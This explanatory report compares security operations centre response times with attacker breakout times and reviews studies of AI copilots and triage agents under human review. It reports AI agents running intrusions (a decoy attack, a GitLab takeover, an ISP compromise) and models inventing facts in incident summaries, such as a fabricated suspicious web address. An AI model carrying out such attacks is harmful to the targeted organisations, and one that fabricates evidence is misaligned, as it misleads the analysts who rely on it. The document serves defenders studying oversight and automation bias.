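The usual measure of an attacker's speed is *breakout time*, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. It matters because isolating one laptop is much easier than finding and isolating twelve machines. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest (2026), another security vendor, gives an average of 34 minutes and a fastest time of 4 minutes. Both companies put the 2024 average at 48 minutes.

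Each vendor measures its own cases and sells faster response, so it is mildly reassuring that the two averages are close. The record times are less informative, because a company that sees more intrusions will tend to see a faster record, and few attackers will match it.

Kohgadai's median wait and median investigation time add up to 68 minutes, more than twice the average breakout time. Medians can't strictly be added, but means can, and the mean wait and investigation time total more than two hours. The defenders are further behind than these figures suggest, because breakout time is measured from when the intruder gets in, while the SOC's time is measured only from when an alert fires.

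Some attackers don't need to break out to a second machine. CrowdStrike describes a group it calls Snarky Spider, which takes over employees' single sign-on accounts through deceptive phone calls. In one case, the group took over an account and stole data from online applications the account could already open, all in under five minutes.

An apparently minor infection can also become serious very quickly. Some criminals specialize in breaking in and then pass the access to another group, which might deploy ransomware. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (Google Cloud, 2026) that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The hand-off is faster because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. Only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved a hand-off,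 according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In those cases, a SOC that ranks the first infection as low priority and leaves it until the afternoon may already have the second group on its network.

Other intruders work slowly. Mandiant found that the median time intruders spent in a network before discovery rose from 11 days to 14, mainly because of long-term espionage and North Koreans working undercover as IT staff. Many of the intruders who stayed hidden longer were in devices at the network's edge that typically produce few logs. Handling alerts faster doesn't help catch an intruder who sets off none, but analysts could spend the time saved on threat hunting. In Kohgadai's survey, 38% of respondents said that a hunt had found malicious activity that their detection tools missed.

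### Attacks run by AI in 2026

The 29-minute average describes 2025, and some attackers have since handed much of the work to agents. Columbus (2026) reports in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* that CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time, a metric it introduced in 2018, although its executives haven't agreed on a replacement. The company has also largely given up on its target of detecting an intrusion in one minute, investigating it in ten and fixing it in sixty. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president there, says that a human attacker issues dozens of commands an hour and an AI agent about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds.

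In July, an AI agent attacked a decoy system that Amazon runs to study intruders. It completed the attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds, without any syntax errors. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, a government body, tested an AI hacking tool called ARTEX in a laboratory, where it took over an outdated server in 35 minutes at a cost of €2 (YAC News, *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says*, 2026). This is one of the few measurements here that don't come from a company with something to sell, though a deliberately outdated server is an easy target.

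A real intrusion at an internet provider went at a similar pace. In The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the attacker was querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first recovered command. Within 13 minutes, the attacker had planted remote-control scripts on three more servers, and data collection continued during the spread to other machines. The compromised servers communicated with an address that hosted the console of an AI hacking platform, but Microsoft says this doesn't show how the operator and the AI divided the work.

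An attacker's ability to recover from failure matters at least as much as its speed. When the servers couldn't connect directly to the outside, the attacker built a relay through another internal machine within minutes. Columbus describes an agent inside an Argentine healthcare organization that ran into a firewall or access control and tried a different route 29 seconds later. Seventeen minutes after that, it had extracted five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the organization's logins. A playbook that blocks one address or connection may therefore delay such an attacker very little, even if it runs instantly. Cutting off the whole machine or account should work better, but it does more damage if the verdict is wrong.

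Speed alone doesn't prove that AI ran an attack, since ordinary scripts are fast too. ReliaQuest says the fastest data thefts of 2025 used scripts and legitimate tools. In an attack covered by Security Magazine, researchers concluded that a language model was composing the commands during the attack, rather than someone having scripted them beforehand. Their evidence included a planning comment that had leaked into the stream of commands and later steps that depended on the output of earlier ones.

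AI-run attacks are still a minority. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents that the security company Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. Rapid7 says that people still drive most attacks and that attackers' use of agents lags behind the technology. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026 in which someone stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. The AI ran on its own in 25, was semi-autonomous in 67, and assisted a person in the other 197. The tracker includes only attacks that someone wrote up, so it can't show how common such attacks are.

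In a SANS survey of 536 practitioners, by contrast, 78% of organizations reported confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks. This is compatible with Rapid7's 8%, because one suspicious email in a year puts an organization in the 78%. In Kohgadai's survey, the most common kind of AI-driven attack was phishing or similar deception with signs of machine-written text. Better phishing gives a SOC more to investigate, but it doesn't shorten the time between break-in and breakout.

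The rise in incidents is clearer than their total number. The tracker lists 80 incidents for 2025 and 177 for the first ten and a half months of 2026. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike's hunters had already recorded three times as many agent-run intrusions in the second half of 2026 as in the first. Some of that growth may come from people looking harder.

### Which delays each model removes

The time from an alert to containment of the attack consists of waiting for an analyst, investigating, getting approval and carrying out the action. The table gives illustrative times in minutes for each. The waiting time and the manual investigation time are Kohgadai's medians, and the copilot again saves a third. The rest are assumptions: an agent takes five minutes to investigate, a person takes five to review its report, and containment takes two minutes by hand and almost none by software.

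| Model | Waiting | Investigating | Approving | Executing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 23 | 45 | 0 | 2 | 70 |
| Copilot | 23 | 30 | 0 | 2 | 55 |
| Human-in-the-loop agentic | 23 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 33 |
| The same, with an approver already watching | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Fully automated, agent | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Fully automated, playbook | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Under 1 |

A copilot shortens the investigation but not the wait. On these numbers, even instantaneous investigation would reduce the total only to 25 minutes, barely under the average breakout time.

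The human-in-the-loop agent starts work immediately, but its request then waits in a queue for a person. This wait now comes after the investigation instead of before it, and accounts for more than two-thirds of the total time. A SOC with this delay would gain more from paging someone than from buying a faster agent. The wait should also shrink during the day if the agent takes most of the work off the analysts, but at night it depends on who is on call. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, the incident responder Matt Bromiley says that on-call rotations assume an attacker will linger. He worked on an intrusion, probably AI-assisted, in which the attacker went from scouting the network to moving through it within minutes.

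The wait for a decision can be much longer than 23 minutes. In September 2026, attackers broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a nonprofit whose volunteers report security flaws. DIVD says AI agents ran most of the attack. Columbus reports that, by DIVD's own timings, it took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and 9 more hours to contain it. The 19 minutes is hard to interpret, because Columbus dates the break-in to September 21, while Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, writes that DIVD noticed suspicious activity on September 24. Either way, containment came about 28 hours after detection.

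The team spent part of those hours assembling in person and agreeing on a plan, and a faster investigation wouldn't have removed that delay. A company with a staffed SOC should do much better, but it can also lose hours if nobody knows who is allowed to take a server offline. Tim Burke, a consultant whom Muncaster quotes, advises organizations to decide in advance who has the authority to contain an attack.

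ReliaQuest compares automated containment, at 4 minutes, with manual containment, at "up to 16 hours". In its press release, the company also calls the 16 hours an average, which contradicts "up to". A year earlier, it had reported as little as 3 minutes for customers with automated workflows and 6.3 hours without automation. People probably didn't become two and a half times slower in a year, so the mix of cases may have changed. Customers also probably automate the simple containments and leave the messy ones to people, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation. Software can disable an account in seconds, but these figures don't show how much faster it would have handled the 16-hour cases.

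Even the fully automated agent in the table is too slow for the 27-second breakout. Only a rule that someone approved beforehand could act in time, and only if the detection software recognized the attack almost at once.

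## What does a copilot change?

A copilot's benefits begin only once an analyst has opened a case.

Suppose the analyst handling the 2 a.m. sign-in finds a dozen related alerts from the mail service, the identity system and the accountant's laptop. A copilot gives her a one-paragraph summary in plain English to start from, where she would otherwise open each alert and work out how they fit together. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) highlights this kind of summary in its description of Microsoft's copilot. The same product explains malicious scripts, turns plain-English questions into log queries, looks up intelligence about attackers and suggests responses, and it can draft the final report.

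The analyst still chooses what to investigate, so she has to know what to ask. If she doesn't think to ask whether the foreign machine has tried other accounts, a thief who is also in a second mailbox stays there. The copilot's summary also influences her choice, because she is less likely to pursue a detail it left out.

### Microsoft's trials

Much of the early evidence comes from Microsoft, which sells the product it tested. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with what is now called Security Copilot. The first, in October 2023, involved 149 novices, who were not required to have security expertise. The second, in December 2023 and January 2024, involved 147 security professionals.

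Participants logged in to a test system containing two staged attacks. One was ransomware. In the other, an intruder took over an inbox and created mail rules, much like the accountant's thief. Half of each group, chosen at random, had the copilot. Everyone answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary.

| Task | Professionals: accuracy | Professionals: time | Novices: accuracy | Novices: time |
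|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining scripts | 12% higher | 10% less* | 34% higher | 22% less |
| Facts of the incident | 1% lower* | 21% less | 25% higher | 17% less |
| Choosing a response | 1% higher* | 26% more | 43% higher | 19% less* |
| Writing a summary | 49% more key facts | 46% less | 80% more key facts | 29% less* |
| Overall | 7% higher | 23% less | 35% higher | 26% less |

Each figure compares people who had the copilot with people who didn't, and an asterisk marks a difference that wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The overall accuracy figures leave out the summaries. Edelman and colleagues adjusted the times for accuracy by estimating how long the people without a copilot would have needed to do equally well.

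The professionals' 7% gain was a rise from 9.07 to 9.74 points out of 15. They barely improved at choosing a response, and they took longer to do it. Edelman and colleagues suggest they were slower because the task was short and the copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

The summary scores are probably less impressive than they look. Security experts listed 15 key facts, and a language model counted how many each summary contained. The researchers didn't instruct it to look for unsupported claims, so a summary could include invented facts without losing points. Participants could also paste in the copilot's own text. Without the copilot, professionals included fewer of the key facts (4.67) than novices did (5.89). The two groups took part months apart, but the difference suggests that length and diligence raise the score at least as much as understanding does.

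A more serious limitation is that the test supplied the questions. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks closely matched the copilot's features, and ask whether it would be as good at "figuring out what needs figuring out". They think the broader incident questions give some evidence that it would, but professionals answered those questions no more accurately with the copilot than without it.

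The novices also overestimated the time they saved by a factor of about seven. Their average estimate was 38 minutes, but the group without the copilot took only about 5 minutes longer. Part of the discrepancy arose because many people in that group gave up early, which shortened their times. Still, it is a good reason to distrust self-reported savings, including the one-third saving used for the copilot figures in the earlier staffing calculation.

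Microsoft found gains of a similar size outside the SOC. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports that administrators with the copilot were 35% more accurate and 30% faster at tasks such as troubleshooting sign-ins.

### Results from working security teams

Bono, Grana and Xu studied real cases rather than staged ones, using records of 95,522 incidents from Microsoft's Defender software between March and August 2024. An incident here is a group of related alerts, which may turn out to be harmless. They compared 89 organizations that had started using Copilot with 88 that hadn't, matching them by features such as industry, country and number of Microsoft security licenses.

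The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose adopters cut their average time to resolve an incident from 100 minutes to 84, while similar organizations went from 100 to 120 because attacks became harder to handle. The method would associate Copilot with a 30% reduction, because 84 is 30% below 120, even though the adopters' own times fell by only 16%.

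Teams handled incidents an estimated 3% more slowly in the first month after adoption, 13% faster in the second and 30% faster from the third month on. Only the 30% estimate was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.0487). Its margin of error runs from almost no reduction in time to a reduction of about half. When Bono and colleagues included very short incidents, the estimate fell to 23% and was no longer significant. They suggest the benefit came late because teams need time to learn the tool, but they can't rule out other explanations, such as analysts adopting it gradually.

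The bigger problem is that adopters may differ from other companies in ways that Microsoft's records don't show. A company might buy Copilot because its security budget has just grown, and spend the rest of the money on more analysts, training and other software, which could also speed up its work. Matching companies by industry and licenses can't remove that effect. Neither can comparing a company with its own past, because the hiring and the purchase happen at about the same time.

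Bono and colleagues also point out that the companies with the most to gain are the most likely to pay for Copilot. Even if the 30% is a real effect, companies that haven't bought it should expect less. The main analysis left out adopters that had used Copilot fewer than 200 times, which would exclude a company that tried it briefly and gave up. Lowering the cutoff to 100 barely changed the result, but it would still exclude some companies that gave up.

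*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 378 adopters and other measures. Adoption was associated with 23% fewer alerts per incident, which might mean that teams stopped attacks before they set off more alerts. It was also associated with 68% fewer reopened incidents, but when the researchers didn't filter the data, that reduction shrank to 19% and wasn't statistically significant. The follow-up has the same selection problem as the first study.

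Neither the trials nor the 30% estimate includes the time incidents wait in the queue. The 2024 study measured time from when an analyst first opened an incident, and it excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve. Closing cases sooner could shorten the wait for a team that was nearly keeping up, but a team that skips a quarter of its alerts will probably spend the saved time on the skipped ones.

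These results also describe an older product. Microsoft's *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense* now presents Security Copilot as a set of autonomous agents, and Microsoft includes it in Microsoft 365 E5, one of its main business subscriptions.

### What analysts ask for

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines what analysts do with a general-purpose model when they can use it however they like, which neither kind of Microsoft study shows. It covers the 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts had volunteered to try the model in their daily work at eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' systems around the clock.

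Commands accounted for 31% of the queries. Typically an analyst pasted in a command from a log and asked what it did. Another 22% involved writing, often with only the instruction "make this better", and 11% involved code, scripts or search patterns. Of the 532 conversations with more than one query, three-quarters had only two or three. A few of the longer ones seem to have been about CVs and performance reviews.

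Use rose from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first summer to more than 30 in early 2024, but it varied widely among the 45 analysts. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 used the model only lightly.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used GPT-4 to make sense of evidence and made the decisions themselves. Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4* reports that only 4% of requests asked for a direct answer. Analysts preferred evidence and context they could use to make their own decisions, according to *AI cybersecurity study*, a statement from CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the research.

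The analysts may not have had much choice. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. Such a model can explain a forwarding rule but cannot check whether the accountant is in Lisbon. Analysts might delegate more to a model that could check such facts.

The queries also don't show how much the answers influenced the verdicts. GPT-4's explanations often pointed out suspicious behavior. One described a command as an attempt to log in as a user without a password. An analyst who asked only for an explanation would also get a large part of a verdict from that answer.

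More recent interviews suggest that the reluctance is partly a preference. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reports and summaries of threat intelligence. A majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analyzing incidents, and over-reliance was a central worry.

### Mistakes in a polished draft

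Report writing seems the safest job to give a copilot, since the investigation is over and the facts are already in the ticket. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on this task at Google, with 18 of the company's security analysts and 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023.

The model first wrote summaries on its own. Analysts compared these with the summaries that colleagues had written at the time, and preferred the human version in 61% of 211 comparisons. They noted missing details in the model's version in 35% of cases and factual errors in 42%, compared with factual errors in the human version in 4%. For malware incidents, which had the most omissions, they preferred the human version 79% of the time.

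Some of the model's errors would be very hard to spot without reading the ticket. One summary gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware. Another said that a project's owner was working to improve security, though nobody had recorded this. Poor writing would rarely have alerted a reader to such errors, since analysts complained about readability in only 2% of comparisons. However, in 41% of comparisons, analysts credited the model with relevant details that the human summary lacked or covered less fully.

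Analysts then wrote some summaries from scratch and produced others by editing the model's drafts. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Analysts reported making at least a moderate amount of factual correction to 44% of the drafts. They still found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%.

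Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited drafts 77% of the time. This test probably favored the copilot, because the participants' colleagues had written the originals during real work, perhaps in a hurry, while participants edited the drafts for a study. The summaries that participants wrote from scratch in the same study would have made a fairer comparison, but Kramer and colleagues didn't use them in this final test.

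Of the 13 analysts who answered a survey afterward, seven preferred working with drafts, five preferred starting from scratch and one had no preference. One complained that when the model made things up, checking took longer than writing the whole summary. Another valued writing summaries because it made them step back from the details and check that the investigation had followed every lead. Analysts may skip that check when a copilot writes the first draft. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than Gemini 1.5 Flash did, but analysts who rarely find errors may stop looking for them.

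### Assistants built inside the SOC

In two studies from 2026, overlapping groups of researchers worked inside SOCs and built AI tools for the analysts there.

In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) describe six months with the security staff of a multinational company in 2025. The researchers' first tool wrote log queries, and analysts initially disliked it. It relied almost entirely on examples from a vendor's website, and because it couldn't read the alert in question, it filled in generic or invented values. The researchers added a box for pasting in logs, and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute queries from their own work. Analysts used the tool more after these changes.

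A second tool was meant to find computers that had stopped reporting to the security software. It needed to fetch data by itself, but the researchers never got the company's approval for that, so analysts had to run it by hand.

The third tool drafted reports on the root causes of incidents. One new recruit said that they started investigations with it "to get an approach", so the copilot was helping to choose that recruit's line of inquiry. This could be good training or a bad habit, depending on the quality of the suggested approach. Hahn and colleagues didn't measure that quality, but studied whether analysts found the tools useful and kept using them.

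*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives much more detail about what analysts kept. Two researchers worked for about 14 months in a university SOC staffed mostly by students. They built an assistant called the Companion, which took a ticket, chose its own searches and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. That made it closer to the human-in-the-loop agentic model than to a copilot, although analysts chose which tickets to give it and could redirect it. The Companion could read the SOC's data but couldn't change anything.

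Analysts hardly used the Companion for the first four weeks. They normally attached screenshots of their evidence to reports, but the Companion gave them only text, which they would have had to check by repeating the searches. The researchers then had the software capture a screenshot of each source it consulted. Use rose over the following weeks, and in the last four weeks analysts ran 48% of all tickets through the Companion. Both studies suggest that a tool's fit with existing habits matters a great deal, and a vendor's standard product may not fit as well.

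Banstola and colleagues examined 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom handled 100 of the tickets. Analysts kept at least some of the Companion's text in the final report in 91% of cases, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. They often kept the evidence and deleted the proposed action.

Local knowledge explained many of the disagreements. The Companion rated 40 tickets as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. In 15 of the 26, someone had set up an encrypted tunnel to a computer on the network. This would look suspicious in many companies, but the analysts knew that students do it routinely.

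The time savings are plausible but uncertain. The two busiest analysts had estimated that a ticket took them 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes by hand, respectively. With the Companion, their median times were 9.9 and 7.6 minutes. The third analyst had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, and took a median of 20.6. Banstola and colleagues estimate an overall saving of 30% to 50%. The saving could be larger, because the measured times include interruptions, but nobody timed the manual work, and analysts may have picked tickets that suited the tool.

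In one case, the Companion invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst found out by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but it shows one analyst checking one claim, and analysts sent a follow-up message of any kind on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

When analysts changed a verdict, they nearly always made it less serious. They raised only two, both from uncertain to malicious. The study's counts imply that they left the verdict unchanged when they closed the 38 tickets that the Companion had drafted as benign. Those drafts may all have been correct, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study would have counted a missed attack among them as agreement.

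## What does human review of an agent's work achieve?

Researchers need to know where an agent's mistakes are to test whether reviewers catch them, so Bono (2025) planted some for *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works at Microsoft and tested the company's own phishing agent, which sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious.

### A trial with planted mistakes

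Bono started with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them (11.8%) malicious, and the agent had classified all 93 correctly. Bono then created mistakes by reversing the agent's verdict on ten malicious and five harmless emails and attaching a plausible explanation to each. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 came with the explanation the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

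In the trial, 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft each triaged 25 emails, five of them malicious. The agent's verdict was wrong for one malicious email and one harmless one. That gave it a precision and recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The Control group (52 people) got the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
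- The Aware group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the five emails it called malicious at the front of the queue. Bono told them that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign ones were right.
- The Blind group (59) got the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but didn't know that an agent had chosen the order.

Analysts who finished in good faith earned $35 to $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. They scored four points for recognizing an attack and one for clearing a harmless email.

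Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the Control group, assuming that 11.8% of emails are malicious and the agent is always right. Under the more pessimistic assumptions that 20% of emails are malicious and the agent has 80% precision and recall, the figure is 3.1 times.

Bono also calculated both figures as if nobody reviews the emails the agent calls benign, which is how the product works. The Aware group did review them, but Bono left that work out. Skipping those emails accounts for 83% of the gain in both cases, and the agent's verdicts and explanations account for the rest. A perfect agent would reduce 1,000 emails to 118, all of them attacks, and anyone reviewing those would find attacks quickly. So the 6.5 mostly measures how much work the agent takes away from people, and is weak evidence of what their review adds.

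### Which mistakes the reviewers caught

The trial's other results bear more directly on review. The table shows how often analysts gave the wrong answer.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group wrong | Control group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted mistake) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Benign | 14% | 35% |
| Attack | Benign (planted mistake) | 46% | 17% |

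Bono concludes that analysts didn't simply accept the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious. They spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group, which had no agent, and weren't significantly more likely to accept a false alarm. But when the agent called an attack benign, they missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result: following bad advice and missing a problem that the machine didn't flag. In the phishing trial, missed problems of this kind rose sharply, but there was no clear increase in people following bad advice.

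Although the study had 167 analysts and 25 emails, the evidence for both results is limited because each analyst saw only one planted mistake of each kind. The 46% is about 26 people out of 56, and the 17% is about 9 out of 52. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001), though its exact size is uncertain. The evidence for the reassuring result about malicious verdicts is weaker, because with groups this small, the true difference in accepted false alarms could be from about 13 points lower with the agent to 25 points higher. Analysts in both groups also judged about half of these harmless emails malicious, so the extra scrutiny didn't achieve much.

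The order of the emails may explain a little of the gap. The Aware group always saw the wrongly cleared attack after the five flagged emails, when they may have been more tired, while the Control group could see it at any point. The Blind group's miss rate for this attack would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono doesn't report it.

Press coverage can make this one study look like several. In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) says that analysts missed three times as many attacks when AI had told them an email was safe. That claim appears to be based on the same 46% and 17%, not on a second study.

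It would also be unfair to call all 26 people careless. They knew that 95% of benign verdicts were right, so each such email had about a 1 in 20 chance of being an attack. Analysts without the agent flagged 83% of these attacks, but also 35% of ordinary harmless emails, so a suspicion that reliable raises the chance only to about 1 in 9. Under the trial's scoring, an analyst gains by answering "malicious" only if the chance is above 1 in 5, so an analyst with only an ordinary suspicion would score higher on average by agreeing with the agent.

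### A thousand emails

The trial's error rates and times give a rough idea of what a SOC would get from each way of using people. One table in the paper lists times of around two seconds per email, but the unit must be minutes. The same table lists total times for the queue of 25 emails as 50.5 for the Aware group and 56.9 for the Control group, and nobody opens and checks that many in under a minute.

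Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. It flags 118 emails, of which 94 are malicious and 24 are harmless. It labels the other 882 harmless, but 24 of those are malicious.

| Who reviews what | Analyst hours | Attacks caught | Harmless emails condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| People triage everything without an agent | 39 | 97 | 310 |
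| Agent alone | 0 | 94 | 24 |
| People review the agent's malicious verdicts | 5 | 83 | 13 |
| People review all the agent's verdicts | 31 | 96 | 133 |

Reviewing the emails the agent judged benign takes about 26 hours, at 1.8 minutes each, and catches about 13 of the 24 attacks it missed, or one for every two hours of work. The reviewers would also label as malicious about 120 harmless emails that the agent had cleared.

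Reviewing the malicious verdicts is much quicker. The reviewers release 11 harmless emails, but they also release 11 real attacks by overruling the agent on 12% of the attacks it found. If a missed attack is four times as bad as a false alarm, as in the trial's scoring, this review does more harm than good. The same may happen with other kinds of AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combines several types of data, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. More detailed displays changed how often they accepted correct advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

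Analysts in a working SOC could do better than those in the trial, who had screenshots and text files from a company they didn't work for and couldn't ask the recipient whether she was expecting an invoice. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts used local knowledge to close some tickets that the AI assistant had rated as uncertain.

On the other hand, the missed attacks in the trial were probably too easy to spot. The agent had recognized all ten before Bono reversed its verdicts. A real agent tends to miss the better-disguised attacks, which are more likely to fool a person too. The trial's catch rate of 13 out of 24 may therefore be optimistic.

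### Should anyone check the benign verdicts?

Bono argues that a SOC should let the agent close benign emails without human review, because analysts agree with most benign verdicts and checking them takes a lot of time but adds little protection. The calculation above partly supports this. An analyst confirms about 16 attacks an hour when reviewing flagged emails, compared with one every two hours when reviewing emails the agent judged benign, so it makes sense to start with the flagged ones.

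However, reviewers add so little partly because the agent's verdict influences them, so their poor results with the verdict in view aren't a good measure of what they could find without it. If they missed only 17% of the attacks, as the Control group did, they would catch about 20 of the 24. But they would also work more slowly and raise more false alarms, so hiding the verdict on all 882 emails would be a poor use of time.

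Bono also claims that the gains come without any loss of protection, but the data don't establish this. With an agent that has 80% recall, analysts who reviewed only the flagged emails found 70% of attacks on average, while the Control group found 79%. Adjusting for experience narrows the gap to 4 points, which isn't statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real difference of a few points. A SOC might accept a slightly lower detection rate to save more than 30 hours, but it should weigh the additional missed attacks against the time saved.

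Human review also lets the SOC find out how many attacks the agent has wrongly marked as benign, and whether that number has grown since attackers changed their methods. The 80% recall in the example comes from people checking the agent's work. The SOC can get much of this information by checking a sample instead of all 882 emails.

### The Dropzone study

A second experiment gave analysts more help and reported larger benefits. In July and August 2025, 148 participants investigated two simulated alerts, one for unauthorized access to cloud storage and one for a series of failed logins. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry association, reports that people who used Dropzone AI's investigation agent finished the first case 45% faster and the second 61% faster than people with ordinary tools. Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About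 AI SOC Agents* gives the average times as 58 minutes with the agent and 105 without it for the first case, and 30 and 78 for the second. It also says that Dropzone commissioned the study. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025) says that Dropzone supported the project but had no influence on its content.

The study also reports "22–29%" higher accuracy, a difference in percentage points. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), 97% of the AI-assisted group and 68% of the manual group reached the right conclusion on the storage case. The figures for the login case were 85% and 63%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* gives the manual group 86% and 81%, which would shrink the gaps to 11 and 4 points. The magazine's figures are probably wrong, because Dropzone's match the alliance's.

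These results are useful, but they don't show whether people can catch an agent's mistakes. The published accounts mention no planted errors. The report covers cases "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding", and accuracy meant correctly saying whether a case needed further action. If both cases needed it, as the descriptions suggest, an analyst who always agreed with an agent that flagged them as suspicious would have scored 100%. A case where the agent wrongly cleared an attack would have been a harder test.

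The alliance also says that the agent helped people resist fatigue. It scored the completeness of each investigation on seven expected steps. From the first case to the second, completeness fell 29% in the manual group and 16% in the AI-assisted group. But the two cases were different, so the smaller drop could mean either that the agent reduced the effect of fatigue or that it was more useful for failed logins.

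Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, although about a third of the manual group was wrong and the group using the agent was usually right. A SOC therefore can't judge the quality of a review by asking the reviewer how confident they feel. Virtualization Review takes the similar ratings as a sign that the agent didn't cause overreliance.

### What practitioners worry about

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organizations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. In almost every interview, over-reliance was rated the highest of five risks of using language models, ahead of invented facts, bias, data leaks and outdated models. The practitioners feared that analysts would let real attacks through. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks"; in earlier interview studies, SOC staff had mostly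 complained about false alarms.

One SOC manager described how reviews lapse. When the model works well, an analyst skips a check because it's easier, and then skips it again. Gradually, the model makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. They and others blamed inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion and the coherent explanations that can accompany wrong answers. They also thought that analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI.

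These are perceptions, not measured error rates. The interviewers also listed and defined the five risks, which may have made interviewees think more about over-reliance. But the phishing trial supports the fear about missed attacks.

Most of the practitioners wanted language models to lean toward false positives and leave the final check to people. The trial partly supports this, since analysts spent more time on emails that the agent called malicious. But leaning toward false positives would also fill the queue with harmless cases, and the trial's analysts wrongly confirmed about half of the false alarms. If a SOC followed this advice without adding staff, its reviewers could have another reason to hurry.

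They also suggested having a second model check the first. This could help, but a second model isn't automatically independent. *Trusting the Tool* is about language models that defer to another security tool's findings. If the second model sees the first one's verdict and explanation, it could make the same mistake as a person who sees them.

### Approval as a habit

The phishing analysts had a couple of minutes per email and a financial reason to be right. A person approving an agent's actions may give each one a few seconds. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the hacker conference DEF CON 34, separates approval from verification. Its software requires people to type what they expect the agent to do before they approve it. The software then plants misbehavior, such as a changed setting or a misleading summary, and counts how often people notice. It also counts how often they object to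 harmless requests, because a person who rejected everything would catch all the planted misbehavior. The abstract gives no results, and neither does the abstract of a companion poster about a pilot in high school computer science classes.

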